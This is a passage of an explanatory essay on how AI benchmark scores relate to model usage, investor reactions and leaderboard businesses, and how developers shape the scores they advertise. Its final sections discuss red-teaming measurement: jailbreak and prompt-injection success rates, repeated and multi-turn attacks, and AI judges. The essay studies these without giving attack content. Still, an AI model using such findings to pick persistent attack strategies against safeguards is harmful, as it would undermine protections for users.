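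A top score wasn't necessary for any of this. Google and xAI sold Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1 on speed and low price, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was not among the most capable models when it came out. Fradkin also describes how programmers kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was cheaper and scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% on a programming test called Aider polyglot and cost $1.25 per million input tokens, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.4% without its reasoning mode and cost $3. The comparison isn't quite fair to Google, because the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on OpenRouter was free but had usage limits. Later in the spring, Gemini gained share as demand for Claude 3.7 flattened.

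### Whether scores predict use at a given price

To find out whether a high score increases a model's sales, economists have to separate the effect of the score from the effect of price, because better models usually cost more. They usually measure the effect of price with price elasticity, the percentage change in use for a 1% change in price.

Demirer and colleagues estimated how demand responds to price using open-source models, which many companies host at different prices. Because these companies sell the same model, differences in quality can't distort the result much. They found an elasticity of -1.11, meaning that a host that charged 10% less served roughly 11% more tokens. Some of that response may come from OpenRouter's software, which sends requests to cheaper hosts unless the user chooses one. The estimate also applies only to choosing between hosts of one model, not to choosing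 between models such as Claude and Gemini. The prices of closed models change too rarely for the same method to work on them.

Lisk tried to get around this by grouping models into products, such as all of a developer's flagship models, whose average price moves as users shift between the models in the group. His elasticity was -0.78, so price mattered somewhat less, but this figure assumes that half of AI use takes place outside the groups he studied. Assuming a third gave -1.10, and assuming two thirds gave a positive elasticity, which would mean that buyers like higher prices. He controlled for each model's Arena score but did not report how much the score mattered. An industry report on OpenRouter data, *State of AI* (2026), also concludes that demand responds weakly to price and that users pay more for models that are clearly better, though OpenRouter's business depends on such users.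 The evidence shows that price matters, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

Nagle and Yue's test comes closest to the question of whether rank predicts use once price is fixed. They took the models on OpenRouter in July 2025 and fitted the equation

$$\log(\text{tokens}) = \beta_P \log(\text{price}) + \beta_B \cdot \text{scores} + \beta_O \cdot \text{open} + \varepsilon$$

where "scores" stands for a set of benchmark results, "open" marks whether anyone can download and host the model, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the other terms miss. They rescaled each benchmark so that a coefficient gives the effect of scoring one standard deviation higher. Among the 127 models with scores on four tests, a model that was one standard deviation better on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had about three times as many tokens. One that was equally far ahead on AIME, a school mathematics competition,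 had about 70% fewer. GPQA and a programming test, LiveCodeBench, had no statistically significant effect. Neither did Arena's scores, in a separate run with 98 models.

The negative link between competition mathematics scores and use probably comes from overlap between the tests, since surely nobody avoids a model for being good at mathematics. A model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, which makes it hard to estimate each test's separate effect. When Nagle and Yue included all the scores together, which left 82 models, the effect of MMLU-Pro was no longer significant either. The scores may still matter as a group. Price and openness alone account for 9% of the variation in use, and adding the four tests brings this to 36%. But the smaller sample also contains fewer obscure models, which could explain some of the improvement.

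Openness had a much steadier effect. In most versions of the equation, people used 63% to 88% fewer tokens on open models than on closed models with the same price and scores. For example, they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more than Qwen 235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen scored higher on GPQA (75% to 67%) and LiveCodeBench (52% to 46%), and it cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1.

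Buyers may care about things that benchmarks don't measure, such as a brand they trust or a supplier outside China. Or the benchmarks may be poor measures of quality, and buyers who tried both models may have found GPT-4.1 better at their work. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right. Their estimate that buyers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to cheaper, higher-scoring open models holds only if benchmarks capture what buyers want. It also rests on a Menlo survey figure of $8.4 billion, which Nagle and Yue treat as total spending in the first half of 2025. Demirer and colleagues describe the same figure as the level that spending had reached by mid-year, up from $3.5 billion in January, so it seems to be a yearly rate. If it is, the possible saving is much smaller.

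Later data suggest that the preference for closed models was partly temporary. Open models had 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter by about mid-2026, according to Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a post on an investor's blog, compared with about 20% in Nagle and Yue's data from the summer of 2025. So cheap models with good scores did eventually find users. They may still bring in much less money, since that 20% of tokens in 2025 accounted for only about 4% of spending.

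Demirer and colleagues found that each extra point on the Artificial Analysis index went with a price about 3.9% higher, so ten points would mean nearly 50% more. Part of the difference presumably covers the cost of running a larger model. But in December 2025, 90% of tokens went to models that scored about 60 or less, although the best model scored over 70. The models people used for programming had the highest average score, at 51, and those used for translation had the lowest, at 32. A first place is therefore worth most to a developer that sells to programmers. OpenRouter's data describe programmers best, since programming accounts for almost half of its recent use, and the platform handles only around 1% of the market. The data leave out people who pay for a chatbot subscription, who might respond to rankings quite differently.

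### Share prices and investors

Stock markets react to new models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that, over the three days around 29 major releases, shares that tend to move with the fortunes of AI returned about 1.1 percentage points more than those that do so least. For 36 releases by other developers, the difference was about 0.3 points. But the study counted any release from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta or DeepSeek as major, regardless of the model's scores, so even a disappointing OpenAI model would count. The result shows that investors pay attention to famous developers, but not whether they read the benchmark tables.

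Two individual releases had much larger effects. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outsiders had analysed the model and the first figures on its use had come out. The reaction to Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was almost immediate, and shares in its rival Zhipu fell 35.1%. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) covers both cases and warns that other important news came out on the same days. Part of the reaction to R1 was to DeepSeek's claim that it had trained the model very cheaply, which could be worse news for investors in American AI companies than the model's capability.

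Bond investors have responded less enthusiastically to major AI model releases. MIT FutureTech reports that Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bonds around these releases and found that long-term interest rates fell afterwards. In standard economic theory, rates should rise if people come to expect much faster growth, so investors seem to have taken the releases as a sign that AI would change the economy less than they had thought.

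None of this measures how much a first place benefits the company that wins it. Anthropic was not yet publicly traded when it launched Fable 5.2, so it had no public share price to track. A Hindustan Times headline said the new models gave Anthropic momentum ahead of its stock market debut, but that is one newspaper's interpretation. Anthropic's value also depends on its revenue, its costs and the mood of the market, and the effect of leading one index would be hard to separate from those. The effect on recruitment is also hard to isolate. Researchers probably like to work where the best models come from, but pay and access to computing power attract them too, and the companies with the best models tend to offer plenty of both.

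### Leaderboards as businesses

The organisations behind the rankings also make money from AI. Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. That May it raised $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz and other investors, and in September it began selling evaluations to other companies, including model developers. Artificial Analysis publishes its index for free and sells subscriptions to more detailed data and private testing, partly to companies that build AI.

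Either company can have a conflict of interest without selling places on its ranking, because the ranking affects the sales of developers who pay it for private tests. Both also have a strong reason to keep the scores honest, since a ranking that people suspect of favouritism would soon be worthless to everyone, including those developers. That reason has less influence on decisions that outsiders rarely notice, such as which tests to drop from an index, which settings to list for a model, or how much to tell a developer before a launch. The techniques that developers use to inflate a ranking rely on some of the same decisions.

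An index's ranking can change even when the models do not. In OpenAI's launch post of September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index by 65.7 to 61.2. About a month later, Tom's Hardware took its figures for the Carbon launch from version 5 of the index, where Astra led by 57 to 49. The most likely reason is that Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, though the two sets of figures may also use different settings. Artificial Analysis has good reason to replace saturated tests, but a developer whose rival gained more than twelve points on it in the process might well ask who had advised on the change.

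OpenRouter ranks models by how many tokens people use. Developers can't easily tune a model for this ranking, because it depends on people choosing to use the model. Demirer and colleagues call the ranking influential and explain that OpenRouter earns its money by charging 5.5% on the credits users buy, whichever model they spend them on. That gives it little reason to prefer one developer to another. But it works with developers, who sometimes test new models on the site under false names before launch. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 first appeared there as Optimus Alpha. OpenRouter also gives apps a 1% discount if they let it count their use in the rankings.

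Research firms have entered the business too. SemiAnalysis, which sells a newsletter about chips and AI, launched GDPx on 1 November 2026 with tasks that 14 outside partners helped write. Kan and colleagues published the late November results in a post for paying subscribers, and used the same post to recruit people to help make the next version the world's best benchmark. So a firm can profit from a well-known test even if no developer pays it. The firm also has a reason to argue that other tests are worse. Kan and colleagues do argue this, on the grounds that other broad tests choose fields by their share of the economy, while AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields.

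### Smaller gaps and shorter leads

First place means less than it did a few years ago because the leading models are now closer together. In 2023, 97 points separated the first and fourth models on Arena, and the gap has since fallen to under 25. By Arena's formula, a model with a 97-point lead wins about 64 of every 100 votes, while one with a 25-point lead wins fewer than 54. Most people who tried the first and fourth models on a few prompts of their own could not tell them apart.

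The leads are also short. Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index for only a few weeks before Fable 5.2 passed it. When GDPx came out, Opus 5.5 led with 12%, but by the end of the month GPT-6.2 Astra had 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had 16.4%. A firm that takes three months to approve a new supplier could see the lead change several times in that time.

A short lead could still be valuable if it comes at launch. Fradkin found that use of a new model jumps at launch and levels off within a few weeks, so a model that leads for only its first month leads when most people are deciding whether to try it. This would help explain why developers put so much effort into launch-day scores even though they know the scores will soon be out of date. The releases Fradkin studied are from early 2025, though, and buyers who have seen dozens of launches since then may have become more patient.

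Cost is a more serious obstacle. Tom's Hardware reported Carbon's cost per task on the index along with its rank. Carbon was cheaper than Opus 5.5 and much cheaper than Fable 5.1, which cost $12.99 per task, but it cost about six times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and about 13 times as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The DeepSeek model scored 32 on the index, against Carbon's 59, but that may be good enough for a company that sorts customer emails, which would then have no reason to pay more for Carbon.

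A general ranking may also not match the work a buyer has in mind. Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index in October but trailed Claude Opus 5.5 on programming and three other models on knowledge work. It came fifth on GDPx with 10.9%. Safeguards explain part of the difference between rankings. GDPx includes cybersecurity and biology tasks, which safety filters sometimes block, and this lowers the overall scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Kan and colleagues published a second table without those fields or alignment, and they think a reader could defend either table as the correct one.

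A buyer with a lot at stake has good reason to test models on its own work, at the prices it would pay. Demirer and colleagues found that different models led in different fields on OpenRouter, and that a leader in one field often lost its place to a newer model within months. Kan and colleagues doubt that most people posting about models online have tasks hard enough to tell the best ones apart. They also write that for many jobs, even Fable 5.2 already costs more than the work is worth.

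## How developers arrive at the scores they advertise

Most buyers see the scores a developer publishes and never rerun the tests. The developer decides which tests to show, which rivals to list, what software to run the model in, how many attempts to allow and sometimes which version of the model to enter. It can make all of these choices in its own favour and still publish only accurate scores.

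### Tests and rivals

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported scores on six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used to launch Claude 3. OpenAI had also used a different set for GPT-4. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a July 2024 essay by Chan, asks whether GPT-4o lost to Claude on the other four. Chan couldn't know, because a missing score doesn't show whether the developer disliked the result or never ran the test.

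GPT-6 Astra raised the same doubt. OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work, GDPval, has tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches, a commentator's blog, pointed out that neither the launch post nor the system card gave Astra's GDPval score, although OpenAI was presenting the model as the start of the AGI era. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored roughly 80 rating points below its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's benchmark of economically weighted tasks. That drop may help explain why the GDPval score is missing, but it's weak evidence, since Astra gained about as much on long knowledge-work tasks.

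The choice of rivals can also make a model look better. Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 84.9% to 67% on HumanEval, a programming test, and by 86.8% to 86.4% on MMLU. The GPT-4 scores came from OpenAI's post of March 2023. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Chan doesn't think Anthropic was unreasonable. Its report had a footnote saying that some Microsoft researchers had got higher scores for GPT-4, perhaps with better prompts. Chan read the Microsoft team's code and found that they had used GPT-4 Turbo without special prompts. After using both models, he still thought Claude 3 was slightly better, so it probably did have a lead, though a smaller one than Anthropic's table showed.

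A missing score can have a similar effect. In the Astra post, OpenAI lists its model at 67.0 on the Artificial Analysis coding index, close behind Claude Opus 5 at 68.1. The post gives no score for Claude Fable 5.1, which leads the index with 70, according to The Next Web. Fable 5.1 was very new, and Artificial Analysis may not have finished testing it on code, though the post includes its score on Artificial Analysis's general index.

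### Prompts and harnesses

GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU when OpenAI had it reason step by step before answering, a method known as chain-of-thought prompting. Under the same conditions as the other models in the comparison, it scored 87.2%. Its lead over Claude 3 Opus was 1.9 points with the first score and 0.4 with the second, so the prompt was responsible for most of the lead that readers saw. Chan doubts that differences of less than a point on such tests mean anything. OpenAI's caption disclosed the method but didn't make clear that the other models hadn't used it.

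By 2026 the harness could make a much bigger difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize ran Astra through these games in two harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The table gives each run's score and its cost to the nearest hundred dollars, using figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

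| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, harness with the provider's own context management | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
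| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI had explained its objection to the standard one in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also cut the oldest moves. OpenAI switched on two features of its API, one that keeps the reasoning and another, compaction, that summarises a long conversation instead of cutting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

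OpenAI argues that the standard harness tests a model in a setup its customers rarely use, because ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex run with both features on. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, which supports this argument. ARC Prize argues that the standard harness makes scores comparable by giving every developer's model the same minimal interface. It also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games while relying only on the notes it chooses to keep.

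The 99.9% is more useful to someone who has already decided to use Astra, and the 62.7% to someone choosing between companies. OpenAI's table set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. In a footnote, OpenAI says it changed two settings for Astra to match real use better, but doesn't say that Sol's score was obtained without them. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score. The same table lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, and The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level. Much of Astra's apparent lead over Opus could therefore come from the software around the models.

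The misleading comparison spread anyway. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness, an omission the site later admitted. ARC Prize now reports both results for models that have them. In November, the two results for GPT-6.2 Astra were still about 30 points apart.

### Attempts, settings and late changes

Astra's best result in the table, 99.9%, comes from the "high" setting. At "max" it scored 98.6%. According to a note in the launch post, the scores are the highest at any setting, so the 99.9% is the best of six. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch had 98.6%. OpenAI probably used the "max" result first and then switched to the better one.

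A developer can also count a task as solved if the model succeeds on any of several attempts. On SRE-Bench, where a model works out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. OpenAI reported both and rightly used the single-attempt figures in its table.

Sol's figures also show why single-attempt and four-attempt scores can't be converted into each other. If Sol had an independent 55.9% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it would have solved about 96% of tasks within four attempts. It solved 68.7%, so most of the tasks it failed on any given attempt were ones it failed on all four. A rival's four-attempt score is therefore a poor guide to its single-attempt score.

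Forlini also compared archived copies of the Astra post from launch day. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copy, then 2%, and by the next evening 4.2% again. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and was back at 87.8% in a later version. The published percentages fit a test with 41 scored problems, so the first drop would amount to only four problems, but it briefly doubled Astra's lead over Fable.

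OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suspect "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, isn't surprised by late changes but wants developers to say what they changed. Several scores returned to their original values and two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test went up, which looks more like confusion between teams than a plan, although the first version that most people could open was one of the more flattering ones.

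### Private variants on Arena

On Arena, where visitors vote between anonymous answers, a developer could enter several versions of a model under false names and publish only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how common this was in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 of these comparisons and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They traced 27 private models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate image ranking, for a total of 43. They found no private models from university laboratories.

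Entering many versions helps even if they are all equally good. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good models, and the voting measures each one with a random error of typical size $s$ (the standard deviation). The chance that any one score comes out less than $1.5s$ above the true value is about 93.3%. The chance that all ten do is $0.933^{10}$, or about one half. So there is an even chance that the best score is more than $1.5s$ too high, and on average

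$$E[\max(x_1, \dots, x_{10})] - \mu \approx 1.54\,s$$

where $\mu$ is the true score and $x_1$ to $x_{10}$ are the measured ones. With two entries the average excess is $0.56s$, and with 27 it is about $2s$.

Singh and colleagues calculate that on Arena, $s$ is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. After 3,000 votes it is 6.3 points, so the highest-scoring of ten equally good entries would score about 10 points too high. That is more than the 7 points that separated first place from second in late November 2026.

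Their simulation gave a much larger effect. They simulated variants with an average score of 1200, drew more and more of them, and recorded the highest score each time. The paper reports the result inconsistently. Its list of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while its description of the simulation and its appendix give about 50 points from 20. Both gains are far bigger than 10 points because the simulated variants differed in true quality, as real ones do when a developer changes the training. The gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had to assume. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a typical spread of about 65 points.

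They also tried the method on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models ranked between them. Then they entered two different versions of a larger Aya Vision model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap between the identical copies was ordinary luck. Arena made this objection in its reply, but a developer with several entries can choose the one that got lucky. The 38-point gap is harder to explain by luck alone, although the margins just overlap.

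In its reply, Arena also dismissed the 100-point effect, saying it came from a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. For 50 equally good entries the formula above gives about 14 points, so Arena's figure is a little low but reasonable. Arena added that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many models as Arena had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere that year. According to The Decoder, a news site, Arena also said it was "a positive thing" if private tests helped developers satisfy millions of people's preferences.

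The main disagreement is about variants that differ in quality. In one of the paper's examples, the variants' true scores typically differ from the average by 20 points, so the best of ten would score about 32 points above the average. About 3 of those points would be luck, which new votes would remove. The other 29 would remain because voters prefer that version. Arena is right that finding a better version is a legitimate use of a ranking. But a developer that enters only one version doesn't get this benefit, and "better" here means better at pleasing Arena's voters.

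Gains from training on Arena data may not carry over to other work. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of this data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with real voters.

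Llama 4 Maverick is an example of a developer tuning one version of a model for those voters and releasing another. In early April 2025 the Meta model reached second place on Arena, which puzzled users because it didn't seem better to them than models ranked below it. The version on Arena was "optimized for conversationality", according to the press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, and differed slightly from the one users could get. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a blog about AI, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and said it would add the public version. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

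Arena has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires a developer that wants a score before its official release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model is different, Arena takes it off the ranking. Any model that a developer first tested under a false name has a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after release. In its 2025 reply, Arena had promised this only for developers that tested more than ten models at once, but it had set the threshold at 2,000 new votes, whereas the current rules give no number. An earlier version from April, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose the standing instructions for their public models, but the current version omits this.

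The new rules deal with luck and with swapped models, but developers may still test several variants in private, withdraw the ones they don't like, and choose the one voters prefer.

### Why benchmarks wear out

Some scores become less informative even when the developer has made every choice fairly. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 checked programming tasks, and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that in at least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, faulty tests rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. This is hard to avoid, because the tasks come from open-source projects whose original fixes are public.

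A model could therefore lose points for a good fix or gain them by reproducing a memorized one. The 82 faulty tasks are about a sixth of the benchmark. In late 2025, the best models were already solving more than three quarters of the tasks, so a large share of the unsolved tasks were faulty, and a new record might show little about programming skill.

Later in 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, the harder successor, and dropped that as well. The Astra post in September reports neither test. Anthropic still included SWE-bench Pro in its system card for Fable 5.1, so readers have one less test for comparing the two companies. Like any developer, OpenAI has an interest in which tests stay in use, but other people can check whether the tests are faulty.

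OpenAI had similar worries about one of Astra's headline scores, because the flaws in ExploitBench are old enough that a model might have read about them in training. So OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that date from June to August 2026. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version. Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% with looser limits on run length. Memory may explain only part of the drop, because the new flaws could be harder, and OpenAI warns that some of them may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's conditions. The launch post gives the 100% in its second paragraph but the 39.0% only in a table at the end.

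One remedy is to keep the tasks secret. Soon after testing Astra, Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index with harder tasks and more private test sets, which it says are meant to prevent gaming. Secret tasks are harder to memorise, but outsiders can't inspect them for mistakes like those in SWE-bench. They have to trust whoever holds the tasks, which is easier when the holder doesn't also make the models.

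### What outsiders can rerun

The best defence of ability scores is that outsiders can often expose a misleading one. ARC Prize had the games, the model and its own harness, so it could publish a score of 62.7% on the same day OpenAI advertised 99.9%. It also publishes its testing code, so critics can check its method for mistakes. Arena has released its ranking code and some of its votes. Chan needed only the Microsoft team's code to find out which version of GPT-4 Anthropic had missed.

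Checking still takes time and money. One run of Astra on the standard harness cost ARC Prize at least $26,000. The 99.9% reached the news without the caveat, even though the lower score was already public. But a developer that knows others will rerun its tests has a reason not to claim too much. Chan thinks the specific numbers in launch posts are almost always correct and that the trouble lies in the broader claims developers base on them.

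Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for Astra's hallucination rate, which comes from an internal test. Reuel and Hardy looked for the method in the system card and found hardly any detail, not even the number of questions. When the rate fell from 4.2% to 2% and then went back up, outsiders could not find out which figure was right. OpenAI lists that rate in its alignment table, where at least three of the other five results also come from internal tests.

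## Why rival models' safety scores are hard to compare

Many safety scores, like Astra's hallucination rate, come from tests that only the developer can run. Even when two developers publish the same kind of number, such as an attack success rate, they have often measured different things, and readers can't tell this from the number alone.

### Tests that only one developer has

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) is a good example of the problem. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model from May 2026, on a private set of difficult conversations drawn from real use. The score is the share of answers that didn't break OpenAI's own policies on forbidden content. The model scored 0.957 on requests for help with nonviolent crime, 0.827 on hate and 0.703 on gore. The table also has scores for three earlier Instant models, but none for any rival.

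GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.703 on gore, worse than the previous model's 0.867. OpenAI built the test set around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.5 Instant is worse than Claude. Even if OpenAI published the test conversations, the comparison would be lopsided, because a rival's models probably have different weak spots. The scoring also follows OpenAI's policies, so Claude could lose points for an answer that Anthropic allows.

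Comparing one OpenAI card with the next also requires care. In the May card, OpenAI merged its harassment category into hate and renamed its violence category "gore". It also tested the latest versions of older models, so their scores can differ from those it published at launch.

Developers have practical reasons for relying on internal tests. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, most of them in industry. When those in industry had real decisions to make, they tested safety with red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, not published benchmarks. One interviewee had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether any developer used it. Another saw only one clear consequence of a score, which was that a good one lets a company call its product okay, and thought companies often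 publicised safety benchmarks as PR.

Five people recruited through the researchers' own contacts and social media can't represent the whole industry, but their account fits the OpenAI card. A developer probably learns more about its own product from an internal test built from real conversations than from a public benchmark, but customers can't use that test to judge which company's product is safer.

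### How many times the attacker may try

An attack success rate depends on the attacker's persistence. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 10% in ten independent tries and 63% in a hundred, because $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. Two developers with equally safe models could truthfully publish 1% and 63% if one reports the success rate for a single try and the other for a hundred.

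*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published study that made this kind of comparison between two ways to jailbreak Llama 2, an old Meta model. The study reported that a new method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an established one on 31%. The new method's inventors had collected 392 answers to each request and used the one that looked most harmful, but they had collected only one answer per request for the established method. A method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing the two-year survival rate under one medical treatment with the three-year rate under another.

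To test what persistence can do without a jailbreak, researchers sent 160 plain harmful requests to a smaller version of Llama 2, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best of 17 specialised jailbreaks in an earlier study reached 88% on the same model, but a different judge scored it, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

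Like Sol's repeated attempts at SRE-Bench, real attacks aren't independent, so the formula can't convert one developer's figure into another's. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a single strong prompt injection attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. By the formula, the success rate would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

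An attacker can also keep trying over a longer conversation. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that the testing firm Promptfoo jailbroke GPT-5.2 in 4.3% of cases at first and 78.5% over several turns. OpenAI's system card for the model had no equivalent figures.

Some benchmarks do test rival models with equal effort. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark that allowed up to 15 attempts against every model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports the results. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, against Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5% and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. Anthropic chose to publish a comparison that it won, but the test came from another company and the gap is too wide to come from rounding.

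In the same results, Opus 4.8, the previous model, had a rate of 0.5% for one attempt and 5.5% for 15. A careless reader could compare its single-attempt rate with the 2.0% for Opus 5 and wrongly conclude that the older model was four times as safe.

### Who decides whether an attack worked

Someone also has to decide whether each answer was harmful, and with thousands of answers this is usually another AI model. If the judge makes different mistakes on different models, it can make equally safe models look unequal. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected attack success rate as

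$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true rate of harmful answers, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as harmful. In their example, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. The first model still gets a rate of 46% and the second a rate of 60%. Those figures work out if the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, against 90% and 30% for the second.

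Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, had its own way of answering safely, which two automatic judges often mistook for compliance with harmful requests. They rarely made that mistake with other models. Yet studies seldom report how accurate the judge was on each model.

The test prompts can also be faulty. Another study's list of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activity against OpenAI's policy. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly fine.

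Better checking would fix some of this, but people also disagree about harm. Li and colleagues interviewed a developer who needed repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling to build a mental health benchmark, because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. Other developers thought such disagreement was part of the subject and that a benchmark shouldn't average it away. People disagree much less about the answers to a multiple-choice exam. Only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

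### Bare models and finished products

Chatbot developers add standing instructions, input and output filters, and monitoring to a model, and any of these can change a safety score without changing the model.

OpenAI ran the content tests on GPT-5.5 Instant without these outer safeguards, which are always in place for ordinary ChatGPT users. The score for sexual content fell from 0.857 to 0.806, a statistically significant drop, and OpenAI pointed to an extra filter meant to keep graphic material from reaching ChatGPT users.

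The same model's safety score can vary widely with its safeguards and the product it runs in. According to VentureBeat, an adaptive attacker got through to Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts without Anthropic's safeguards and 2.09% with them. Results differed by a factor of about ten across the four kinds of product that Anthropic tested. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where it has standing safety instructions, than through the bare API. The claude.ai result is more relevant to an office that uses the chatbot, and the API result to a programmer who builds on the API.

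Dangerous-capability tests make comparison harder still, because testers want to know the worst a model could do. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 Instant as High for cybersecurity based on tests at a very high reasoning setting, although it released the model at a low one. That is sensible caution, but if a rival tested its model only at the setting customers use, the rival's lower score could just reflect a lower reasoning setting.

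### Safety tests that become too easy

Safety tests saturate, as ability tests do. OpenAI introduced its current content tests because models scored so well on the older "Standard" tests that those no longer showed much progress. Scores on the new tests are lower because the conversations are harder, so readers can't combine the old and new scores into one trend. OpenAI partly made up for this by running older models on the new tests, which only OpenAI could do.

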